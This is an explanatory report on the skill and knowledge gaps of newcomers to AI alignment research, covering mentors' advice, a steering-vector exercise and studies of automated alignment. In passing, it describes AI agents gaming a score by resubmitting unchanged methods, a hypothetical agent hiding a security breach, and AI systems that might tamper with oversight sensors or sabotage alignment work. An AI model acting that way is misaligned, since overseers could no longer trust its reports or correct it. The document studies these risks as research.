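# Common skill and knowledge gaps among newcomers to alignment research

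## Who enters alignment research and what the work asks of them

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Alignment researchers work at the companies that build the systems, universities, non-profits and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The field is small and young. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in *AI safety technical research* that only about 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. MATS, a large programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, has taken in 631 people since late 2021, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, so much of the field must be fairly new to it.

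A newcomer is someone in roughly their first two years of alignment research, whether a student or an expert from another field. A gap is a skill or piece of knowledge that the work requires and that newcomers often lack. Mentors, the experienced researchers who supervise newcomers' projects, repeatedly describe much the same gaps, and so do employers.

### An empirical project from question to write-up

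Most openings are in empirical work, meaning experiments on existing AI models. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) splits an empirical project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. He does not offer this as the only way to work. Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, which is a common first field for newcomers.

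The example starts with the question of what changes in a language model during chat fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a system for continuing text into one that answers requests. Picking a question takes research taste, the judgement of which questions are promising, how to scope them and when to stop. It also takes some knowledge of the literature, since somebody may have already answered the question. Newcomers tend to have little of either, so Nanda advises them to take their first problem from a mentor or to replicate a published paper and extend it.

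The question is still far too broad to test, so the researcher explores for a while, reading the model's answers, changing the prompts, plotting the activity inside the network and looking for anything odd. The skill at this stage is running many small experiments quickly without much of a plan, which can be uncomfortable. Nanda thinks junior researchers often stall here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step.

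With luck, exploration yields a hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis is that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the special marker that closes the user's turn. Scoping means narrowing a broad question to one that the available people, time and computing power can answer. One person with a small open model could plausibly test the hypothesis about the marker in a couple of weeks, but nobody could work out everything that chat fine-tuning changes in that time.

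Somebody then has to write code that loads a model, feeds it a few hundred requests and records the internal activity at the marker. This takes research engineering, and a good part of that skill is noticing errors that produce no error message. For instance, open models expect different conversation formats, and a model that receives the wrong one may still answer, only somewhat worse, so a researcher can collect days of corrupted data before suspecting anything. AI agents now write a good deal of such code, but the skill still matters. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that experienced engineers catch and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it unchanged.

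One possible experiment is to run the model on a request about cooking, copy the activity at the marker, and paste it into a run on a request about tax law. If the answer shifts towards cooking, the model was getting the topic at least partly from the marker. If nothing changes, it was probably getting the topic directly from the request. This step uses experimental design, and by Nanda's standard a great experiment separates several plausible hypotheses and is practical to carry out.

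The researcher needs to rule out other explanations before treating a drift towards cooking as a result. Perhaps copying the activity at any position near the end of the request would do the same, in which case the marker is nothing special. The researcher can test this by copying the activity at the last ordinary word instead. Perhaps the two requests differed in length or tone as well as topic. Checking these possibilities takes scepticism about one's own findings, and Nanda, in *My Research Process*, guesses that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their researchers lacked it. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that it never tested. His estimate is an impression, though he has supervised more than twenty papers.

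The last stage is the write-up, which requires clear writing and honesty about the work's limits. The researcher compresses months of work into a few claims, each with enough evidence to satisfy a doubtful reader. Researchers tend to find holes in their argument only at this point and then have to return to an earlier stage, which is one reason Nanda recommends that the newcomers he supervises start writing a month before a conference deadline.

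Feedback comes much faster for some of these skills than for others. A programmer usually learns of a bug within minutes or hours, but a researcher may take months to find out whether a question was worth asking. A newcomer on a three-month programme finds this out perhaps once.

### Theoretical work and threat models

Theoretical researchers reason about future systems more than they experiment on present ones. 80,000 Hours describes them as looking for properties that a safe learning algorithm should have, then for algorithms with those properties or ways to check whether a system has them. Many spend much of their time proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks. There are fewer such jobs, and Richard Ngo wrote in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that success in them seems to take exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and nuanced philosophical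 intuitions. The Alignment Research Center, one of the few organisations hiring for theory in 2023, was nonetheless open to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad mathematical knowledge and long prior thought about alignment.

A third option, "conceptual research" with neither proofs nor experiments, attracts many beginners. Ngo advises them to assume that it is useless until it becomes code or theorems, and that they will have to do that conversion themselves. His main exception is work on threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. For example, a company might let an AI agent maintain its security software, and the agent might hide a serious breach because its training rewarded it for hiding mistakes. Ngo finds even most threat model work too vague to use.

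Threat models matter to experimenters too, because they connect an experiment to a danger. In the summer of 2023, MATS required every participant to submit a research plan halfway through the program. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, the plan had to include the threat model or risk factor behind the research, a theory of change (an account of how the research would reduce that threat), and a concrete project.

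### The people who come

Accounts of newcomers regularly mention three programmes. MATS is a selective, funded fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Its main phase usually lasts twelve weeks, in Berkeley or London, though MATS set ten for its autumn 2026 cohort, the first since it moved to three cohorts a year. It also publishes studies of whom the field wants to hire. ARENA is a programme of up to five weeks in London that teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety through coding exercises, such as building a small language model from scratch. BlueDot Impact is a non-profit that runs introductory online courses. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes thirty hours of reading, writing and group discussion, with a separate project programme afterwards. The organisation says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

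Training programmes admit people with varied backgrounds. Rocket and colleagues report that, of the 60 MATS fellows in summer 2023, 37% had a bachelor's degree at most, 40% had or were taking a master's, and 23% had or were pursuing a doctorate. ARENA used to draw mainly mid-career software engineers, but it reports that in its summer 2026 cohort of 26, twelve people held or were working towards doctorates and only one was a software engineer when they joined. These figures cover only people who were admitted, in ARENA's case from 571 applications, so they are weak evidence about everyone who tries to enter the field.

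Students have time and recent coursework, but they have usually never finished a research project. They are also the most likely to be unsure what the jobs are, and BlueDot describes its early-career applicants this way. Ngo warns junior researchers in general about conceptual research, but students have the least experience to help them resist the temptation.

A software engineer can build things that work. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong one could apply straight away to be a research contributor, someone who carries out experiments, even without a background in machine learning. Research leads, who propose projects and set direction, need more taste and more theory, and engineers have had less occasion to acquire either. (MATS sorts researchers more finely, into Iterators who run experiments quickly, Connectors who originate research directions and Amplifiers who manage and communicate.)

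Machine learning researchers arrive with nearly every skill that the marker project needs, but they often don't know the argument for why the work matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to seek the same intermediate ends, such as staying switched on.

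Academics from other fields bring research habits but misjudge the prerequisites. ARENA's 2026 cohort included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Ngo finds that physicists and mathematicians in particular expect to need a long period of theory first, because they do not realise how shallow deep learning is compared with their own subjects. He thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin and that coding matters much more.

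Some newcomers are long-time readers of alignment forums, public websites where much of the field's argument takes place. Ngo notes that alignment has far more supporters than researchers. These readers may know the case for risk thoroughly but never have run an experiment on a model. Field's survey is weak evidence of the same pattern. The safety researchers he surveyed knew alignment concepts better than other respondents did, but knew standard machine learning slightly less well. However, they made up only about a tenth of his sample, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

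Many people fit more than one of these types. For example, a physicist may have read alignment forums since school. Some of the descriptions also come from organisations with courses to fill, which may bias them.

### The gaps and the kinds of evidence for them

The table lists the gaps that mentors, employers and researchers report, and the main kind of evidence for each. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

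| Gap | How it shows | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few experiments | Months of reading before any code | Mentors' accounts |
| Weak research engineering | Unreliable experiment code; trouble with large codebases | Employer interviews |
| Poor choice and scoping of projects | Projects too large to finish, or remote from any threat model | Mentors' accounts, employer interviews |
| Little independence | Constant need for guidance on the next step | Employer interviews |
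| Holding back unfinished work | Mentors and peers see results late | Mentors' accounts |
| Unfamiliarity with the case for risk | Basic alignment concepts unknown to skilled researchers | Surveys |
| Outdated beliefs about AI systems | Claims about "AI" that rest on models well behind the frontier | Audits of publications |
| Rediscovery | Known methods presented as new | Comparisons with earlier literature |

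Mentors watch newcomers closely for weeks and see their work in more detail than anyone else. But they remember the striking cases and seldom count the ordinary ones. Nanda says that his account reflects his own experience and may not apply to others. Mentors also read one another's advice, so agreement among five of them is somewhat weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

Employers know what the jobs require, but they meet only the people who apply. They also rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues, so they may never look closely at a candidate nobody in the field knows. MATS describes its 2025 interviews as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

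Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, so his results could be biased in either direction. Unfamiliarity with the arguments is more common than he found if researchers with no interest in safety were the most likely to ignore him. It is less common if many of those who didn't reply already knew the arguments and saw no point in another questionnaire.

Audits can cover many papers, but they don't show what the authors knew. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and, where the data allowed, compared the models tested with the best ones available at the time. An author may have known that a better model existed but lacked the money or access to test it. The papers also come from fields such as medicine, law and education, so few of their authors are likely to be newcomers to alignment. Comparisons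 with earlier literature have a similar limitation. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, collects complaints from language-processing researchers, many of them posted on social media, that interpretability newcomers had reinvented existing tools. A missing citation is easy to verify, but it does not show whether the author had never heard of the earlier work or had left it out.

Training programmes mostly ask participants to rate themselves before and after. Someone who has just discovered how much there is to know may think worse of their starting point than they did at the time. ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been, though this is also self-assessment. Most thought the ratings were about right, a sizeable minority thought they were too low, and two thought they were too high.

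Mentors' ratings avoid that problem, but they tend to be generous. Rocket and colleagues report that in the summer 2023 cohort, mentors rated their enthusiasm for a fellow continuing the research at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of fellows. When nearly everyone scores well, it is hard to tell from the ratings who lacks which skills. Recruitment records are harder to inflate because they count who applied and who got in, but they leave out the reasons. Only experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of learning can show cause and effect, and their results apply to alignment newcomers only as far as the task resembles alignment work.

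## Mentors' accounts: much reading, few experiments

In his guide for people entering mechanistic interpretability, last updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda warns them not to spend months reading papers before writing any code, which he calls a common mistake among "academic types". One reader described this habit in a reply. They would follow links until they found different advice, wonder whether to take it, and carry on until the next article changed their mind again. They thought they had learned much less this way than they would have by just trying something.

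Nanda wants beginners to skim many papers and study at least one closely, summarizing it and working out why it was written. But he thinks that interpretability is an experimental subject and that papers make more sense to someone who has run a few experiments. In earlier advice, he said beginners should spend at least a third of their learning time writing code and playing with the insides of models.

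### Fast skills first

The reasoning behind this rests on feedback. Nanda sorts research skills by how long people usually wait to find out whether they did well.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; spotting a bad idea before working on it |
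| Months | Having good research ideas |

People learn by trying things and seeing what happens, so they learn the skills at the top of the table much faster. Nanda therefore tells beginners to practise those skills first and mostly ignore research taste until later. This is why he sends them to mentors or published papers for their first problems. For example, researchers have found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses a request, and a beginner could look for the same direction in a newer model.

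He also warns that novices often become confident in their own ideas well before they can tell when an idea is bad. He doesn't mind if they pursue one or two such ideas and turn out to be wrong, as long as the project is short.

Nanda's schedule has three stages. The first is at most a month of basics, or about 200 hours, in which the beginner codes a small language model from scratch, learns the main techniques and does some of ARENA's exercises, using AI models as tutors. He says not to wait until this feels finished before moving on. The second is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. In the third, the beginner works in sprints of one to two weeks and drops the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks really promising. He wants people to leave worries about novelty, or about whether the field has moved on from a topic, until this stage.

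After every short project, the newcomer spends at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made and what they would do differently. This gives them some practice at the slower skills. Someone who wrote down why an experiment seemed like the right choice can check a week later whether it was. To develop research taste, Nanda similarly suggests that newcomers predict a mentor's answer to each question before a meeting, then compare. They can do this with papers too, by stopping after the introduction and guessing the methods and results.

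The schedule fits Nanda's field particularly well, because a simple experiment on a small model can take minutes. Someone who trains large models may wait days for each result and would finish far fewer projects in a month.

### A worked example: the happiness vector

In one of Nanda's starter exercises, which he describes in only two sentences, the beginner uses subtraction to make a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. The exercise is a small version of a technique in current use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes "persona vectors", which researchers build with the same subtraction and use to monitor and control a model's character traits.

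Nanda suggests GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each token through 12 layers. After each layer, the model's state at a token is a list of 768 numbers, known as activations. The beginner asks a stronger AI model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small and records the activations at a middle layer, say the sixth. (Nanda leaves out the first token of each prompt because its activations are often abnormally large.) Averaging over the tokens and prompts gives one list of 768 numbers for the happy set and another for the sad set. The steering vector is the difference between them:

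v = mean(happy) − mean(sad)

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common. Suppose there were only two activations, one that tracked mood and one that tracked whether the text was in English. The happy average might be (3, 5) and the sad average (1, 5). Then v = (2, 0), which leaves only the mood part. But any other difference between the sets also remains. If most of the happy prompts are about weddings and most of the sad ones are about hospitals, v will partly represent the difference between weddings and hospitals.

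GPT-2 Small then continues neutral prompts, such as "Yesterday I went to". At each token, the program replaces the sixth-layer activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Another AI model rates how happy each continuation sounds. If the experiment works, the ratings rise as α increases from zero and fall when α is negative.

A beginner could understand all this from reading alone. Actually doing it means making several decisions that the description leaves open.

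Beginners need to choose a layer and a strength for steering, and the best choice of each depends on the other. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), researchers steered a model playing a human user, trying 31 layers at three strengths each. Steering worked best in layers 11 to 13, where the highest strength also did best. From layer 16 onwards, the highest strength often did no better than the lowest, and in the last layers it sometimes did worse. A beginner who fixed the layer at 20 and tuned only the strength might conclude that steering barely works.

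*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked. The beginner therefore can't tell from the vector what strength to use, and has to try several and look at the text that comes out.

At high steering strengths, the model tends to babble. "Joy joy wonderful joy" could still get a high happiness rating, so the rater should also score fluency, and the beginner then has to decide how to combine the scores. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) takes the ordinary average of concept and coherence scores, which would give perfectly joyful babble about half marks. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of fluency, relevance and instruction-following scores and sets the total to zero if any of them is zero, so the babble would get zero.

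Even if the ratings go up and the text stays fluent, any push of that size might have made the text sound more excitable. To check, the beginner draws a vector of 768 random numbers, rescales it to the same length as v (the square root of the sum of the squares), and repeats the experiment with it in place of v. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d. For GPT-2 Small that is about 0.04, so the random vector is almost perpendicular to v and contains hardly any of whatever v represents. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same control and reports cosines within about 0.02 of zero in a larger model.

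Experienced researchers have made this mistake too. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a method for making models forget selected knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by finding a meaningful vector, but later researchers found that a random vector did just as well, because the vector only needed to be big enough to break the model.

In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left the model's score at about 3.22, while a vector for making analogies raised it to 3.94. The control result was less clear in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), where a single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by about 7 percentage points at one strength and 8 at another. The real direction still differed from the random one by 18 to 34 points, so the finding held up, but an effect of 5 points would have meant very little. Using several random vectors is safer. *What Does Activation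 Steering Control?* (2026) used five and got nearly the same result with each.

The beginner also needs to check the rater. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), AI raters from different model families chose between the steered answer, the unsteered answer and a tie, and agreed on only 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons. Rewording the rater's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching raters did. By contrast, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) compared an AI rater with a person on whether 250 responses were refusals, and they agreed on 248. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since only one involves a human, but AI raters are plausibly more reliable when the categories are clear than when they have to judge degrees, as they do with happiness. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives an intermediate result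 for vectors made by this kind of subtraction. Its three AI raters had an agreement score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Raters can also agree because they share a bias, so the beginner should personally rate a few dozen continuations without knowing which ones came from the steered model.

To claim that the vector is useful, the beginner also has to show that steering works better than changing the model's instructions, as Nanda points out. With a modern chat model, the instruction "be cheerful" might work better than the vector, and it takes a few seconds to type.

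Researchers write most of these choices down, usually in an appendix, but a newcomer who has never had to choose a layer has little reason to read about choosing one, and probably wouldn't remember it. This is a decent argument for mixing reading with experiments, as Nanda recommends, though it doesn't show how much of each to do.

### Quick sanity checks

The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan describes a related problem in people who are already running experiments. In *My most common advice for junior researchers*, posted in April 2026, he recommends quick sanity checks, which are low-effort tests of whether an idea, dataset or result makes basic sense. He thinks a few of these could often have saved researchers days or months of wasted work.

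Many of Chan's checks amount to looking at the data. Someone studying AI agents can count how often an agent tried to use its tools and how often it succeeded. Chan has often seen cases where the software around the agent was broken or the agent could not use it properly. He has also worked on research where a model's reasoning mode was accidentally off, which a glance at the length of the reasoning would have shown.

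Another of his examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Chan looked at a response from Claude Opus 4 to the ten-disc version. The model had called the task "extremely tedious and error prone" and declined to write out all the moves, but it showed that it could implement the algorithm. Anyone who saw only a score of zero would have misjudged what the model could do.

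With the happiness vector, a beginner could set α to zero and check that the output matches the unsteered model's, then read five continuations at each steering strength. This would catch many mistakes in about ten minutes.

Chan also describes how people take his advice too far. Someone starts a five-minute check and three hours later is building a system that uses an AI model to classify every variable they can think of. By this standard, a full comparison of several AI raters would be excessive for a starter exercise, though it might be necessary for a paper.

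His evidence is mostly recollection, and his one rough estimate comes from an introductory AI class he helped teach. He thinks working through the code on a four-node graph would have caught maybe half of the bugs students brought him. Those students were learning standard algorithms, and nobody has made a similar estimate for newcomers to alignment.

### The seven traps of 2022

Complaints about too much preparation predate Nanda's guide. The first trap in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash, 2022, written with Thomas Larsen) is the belief that newcomers must catch up on the literature before contributing their own ideas. The last is spending too long on mathematics and computer science, either taking degrees or trying to finish long study lists. The post mentions two such lists, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment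 organisation, and one by the researcher John Wentworth.

The post points out that such programmes usually take several years, and claims that people can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. It recommends learning linear algebra, probability, basic machine learning and the differentiation half of multivariable calculus very well, then learning anything else as the work requires it. In a guide to the prerequisites for interpretability, Nanda and Smith agree that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. This is probably right for experimental work but much less convincing for theory, where Richard Ngo thinks success takes exceptional mathematical skill.

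Akash and Nanda both discourage long reading. Nanda wants newcomers to run experiments, while Akash, in the 2022 post, wants them to write down naive hypotheses before other people's ideas make it harder to have their own. Several of the other traps in the post are also about deference, such as rarely questioning a senior researcher's framing, or working on that researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment.

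The post also casts doubt on some of the practice that Nanda recommends. It describes "skilling up" in machine learning as a proxy goal, one that people pursue because it looks useful after they have forgotten what it was for. A newcomer who spent two months on throwaway projects could make this mistake while following Nanda's advice perfectly. The post recommends knowing which skills one is learning, which problem they are for and what would be a reason to stop.

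Commenters objected at the time. One asked how anyone was supposed to reach the frontier in six months. Another noted that many researchers who have made important contributions have doctorates. The same commenter argued that because nobody had come close to solving alignment, nobody could know whether the successful researchers of the day had prepared in the right way. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, added that alignment experts seem to assume newcomers are all in their early twenties with no other expertise. He thought that people who had already had a career in another field might avoid several of these traps but fall into others, such as believing that alignment would advance five times faster if everyone understood their old field. He admitted he had done this himself.

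### The case for reading and thinking longer

Akash warned in the post that every trap has an opposite. A newcomer can neglect mathematics their work requires, or ignore the literature and spend a month on a problem somebody solved years ago.

The more serious disagreement is about conceptual work. MATS's profile of Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions where nobody can verify the answer and argument is the best way to make progress. No five-day experiment will settle such a question. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the alignment writer TsviBT argues that researchers may have to ask things that hardly seem like questions, such as what a concept is. TsviBT recommends alternating between producing ideas freely and discarding them harshly,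 so that each round starts from better ideas. TsviBT also thinks that the most important problems are the ones on which it is hardest to show progress, so people who work on them get less funding and mentorship.

According to *How to do conceptual research*, an account of a conversation with Oesterheld, he had spent the equivalent of six months' full-time work, spread over two years, thinking about one bargaining problem by the time he came up with surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an AI system is given to care about, so that anyone trying to threaten the system threatens that goal and not something its owners value. Nanda's guide suggests seriously considering a change of direction after two days without learning anything new, and a strict version of that rule might well have stopped Oesterheld early. But he was finishing pieces of work as well as reading and thinking.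 Much of his time went on narrow, specific projects, including a model of how moral advocacy in China might affect which bargaining problems arise.

Defenders of conceptual work also say that experiments depend on it. Suppose one group of neuroscientists finds that the brain reabsorbs a chemical messenger in about 1 millisecond, and another finds that it takes about 10. Repeating both experiments may just produce the same two numbers. At some point somebody has to suspect that one group isn't measuring what it thinks it is. The happiness vector requires the same kind of thought, since the rater may be scoring exclamation marks rather than happiness.

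On the other side, Ngo advises people working without a mentor to choose research with fast feedback, and tells even theoretically minded newcomers to plan on using models regularly. *Part 2 - rant on LW culture about how to do research*, a post about the forum LessWrong, complains that the forum's culture makes it harder to do research at all. It criticizes a cluster of ideas, including the belief that alignment differs from ordinary science because repeated experiments will not be enough. The writer admits to ranting and to not giving the best arguments for the opposing view. Still, a beginner who absorbed that belief might feel that no experiment was worth starting.

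Theory can provide quick feedback too. One of Chan's checks is to try a claim on a tiny example. A newcomer who claims that some measure of similarity is a distance can test it on three points and see whether it gives the same answer in both directions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, fails this test. Akash suggests a group exercise in which people propose solutions to alignment, break one another's proposals, patch them and try again. Participants get objections within minutes, although an objection may be wrong and no experiment will show that.

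Much of the dispute stems from differing views of existing research. Newcomers do best to learn to run experiments quickly if the current directions are promising and short of workers. But if those directions are mostly mistaken, these newcomers will become very efficient at work that doesn't matter, and a year of slower thought might be more useful. Some people on the forums have proposed paying newcomers to investigate the problem from scratch for one to four years. Even a supporter of the idea concedes that it would be expensive and may be "a waste of hope" for most of them.

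Another complaint is that neither approach teaches people to think of anything new. A page on Issa Rice's wiki, *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, describes the field's implicit plan as reading books and posts, joining discussions and hoping that good thinking follows by osmosis. Rice found only three useful articles on the subject, all by the researcher Abram Demski. The page proposes a list of easy open problems, like those that supervisors give to first-year doctoral students, and says that mentorship would help without saying how to provide it. Some programmes have tried to teach originality since then or around the same time. MATS, for instance, planned workshops on research strategy and originality for its summer 2023 cohort. Nanda's schedule leaves original ideas until last, so it would answer the complaint only if the fast skills make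 the slow ones easier to learn. He believes they do, but this is the least tested part of his argument.

All of this is testimony without a comparison group. Nobody has had half of a group of similar newcomers read for three months and the other half start experiments in the first few weeks, then compared their research a year later. Nanda doesn't say how many of the people he has met read for too long, or how they did afterwards. A mentor is also unlikely to notice the months of reading behind a newcomer who then does well. And people without a mentor, access to computing power or much confidence may read because they don't know what else to do, in which case telling them to write code wouldn't solve the underlying problem.

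Mentors' own careers are a poor guide for similar reasons. When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had achieved so much so early, he said it was "mostly luck" and that he had entered interpretability when the field was tiny and growing fast. Oesterheld is a single success, and nobody has counted the people who thought about a problem for two years and came up with nothing. For someone interested in experimental work, the best argument for Nanda's advice may be that it is quick to test. The happiness vector takes a day or two, and a newcomer who gets stuck will at least know what to read about next.

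## Mentors' accounts: projects too large to finish or too remote from the risk

Mentors describe two opposite mistakes that newcomers make when choosing a project. Some plan to solve alignment outright, which nobody could finish in a three-month fellowship. Others choose a project that they can finish but that has no real connection to a threat model. Correcting the first mistake can lead to the second, because the easiest way to shrink a project is to leave out the hard part.

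### Plans to solve alignment whole

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), John Wentworth argued that newcomers' first ideas for alignment research aren't very different from one another. He was answering people who thought funders should pay almost anyone willing to try, on the venture capital reasoning that if nobody can predict which few bets will succeed, funders should make many different ones. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI", such as an AI that interprets another AI's internals or points out problems in its plans. People who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. People with a background in theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what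 people want from their behavior. Wentworth started with a version of that himself.

The 75% figure is a guess, and Wentworth calls the whole post subjective and tentative. He had trained about a dozen people through MATS that summer, so he had seen plenty of first ideas, but he doesn't say how many.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who posts as evhub, replied that he thought these ideas were reasonable directions, though nobody knew how to make them work yet. The problem was that they were "entire research topics unto themselves". Another commenter, Nicholas Kross, had come to the same view of their own early ideas after talking to people at a conference.

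A newcomer should drop a bad idea, but they can keep a topic and narrow it to a project. For example, "Train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans" is a topic because it leaves open which plans, which flaws, and who decides whether a flaw is real. Different answers would give dozens of projects, some of which might take a week.

Wentworth mostly wants newcomers to move on from their first ideas. He thinks they typically take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful, and that they can shorten this by looking for flaws in their plans, preferably with peers. He suggests using changes of project as a rough measure of progress. He estimates that the MATS training that summer saved the median participant about three years.

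Several commenters worried that this would teach people to give up on ideas too early. One thought the field rejected ideas for not being guaranteed to work, when it should reject only those guaranteed to fail. Wentworth answered that newcomers often defend a plan by saying that one particular failure is unlikely, without noticing that it is one example of a whole class of failures. Radford Neal pointed out that the standard objection to an old idea may be wrong, and that a newcomer is less likely to discover this after hearing the objection from a mentor in person. Wentworth said he gave his trainees very little feedback on their ideas, mainly so they wouldn't defer to him. Quintin Pope argued that it is very hard to reason correctly about such ideas without experiments, and that the alignment community was dismissing useful ones for bad reasons.

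### One of the bad ideas, four years later

By 2026, AI agents were good enough for researchers to try the most popular idea on Wentworth's list. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would make other models behave better.

They first narrowed the topic to ten specific failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which they define as caving to a user's stated belief. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

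The score came from three to five safety tests per failure. On each test, the agents' result was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would get 30/60, or 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving the model on one test and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

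The scores rose for all ten failures. In every case, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They averaged two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

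This comparison favors the agents, because they could see their scores and revise, while the researchers had one attempt. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores per failure, against roughly four human ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. That is better evidence that the agents didn't need a human to suggest a method, though all of them had read human literature.

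On three of the seven failures, none of the researchers' ideas improved every safety test while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The scoring was strict, but the researchers had published on the subject and apparently still couldn't tell in advance which ideas would work. A newcomer has even less reason to trust a plan they haven't tried.

Hubinger's description of the idea has proved more accurate than Wentworth's. "Use AI to align AI" contained workable projects, although somebody first had to choose the failures, tests and budget. A newcomer who proposed it in 2022 also had no agents that could do the work.

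The study doesn't settle whether the idea would work for the hardest parts of alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to align their successors. Even if no agent sabotages the work, the results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. People would then be wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system. Bowkis and colleagues expect this because important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise.

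Chen and colleagues largely avoid the problem by choosing failures that existing tests can measure, and they accept that their results may not carry over to research without such tests. They still caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance.

The study also included one harder trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version reached an alignment score of 65% after about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This result is encouraging for the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, but the score covers only the same ten failures.

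Newcomers may need to reconsider which part of a project they practise. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul suggests giving agents the tasks whose output is an easily checked number, while people decide which numbers are worth improving and build threat models. The agents in Chen's study cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers, so a newcomer who picks a well-defined failure and searches for a training method that lowers its score is now competing with much cheaper agents.

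### Tidy projects remote from the danger

Wentworth later worried more about small projects than large ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on, and funders, who tend to prefer established directions anyway, keep paying him. After enough rounds of this, most of the people left in the field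 are working on easy problems, even if nobody has made a foolish decision. He accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, since the same selection would happen either way.

His other, less generous explanation involves a third newcomer, Carol, who starts on Alice's problem and notices that a capable AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. For a moment she wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she has no idea where to begin, so she turns back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason, such as that the easier version is a useful step or that future AI systems will handle the rest.

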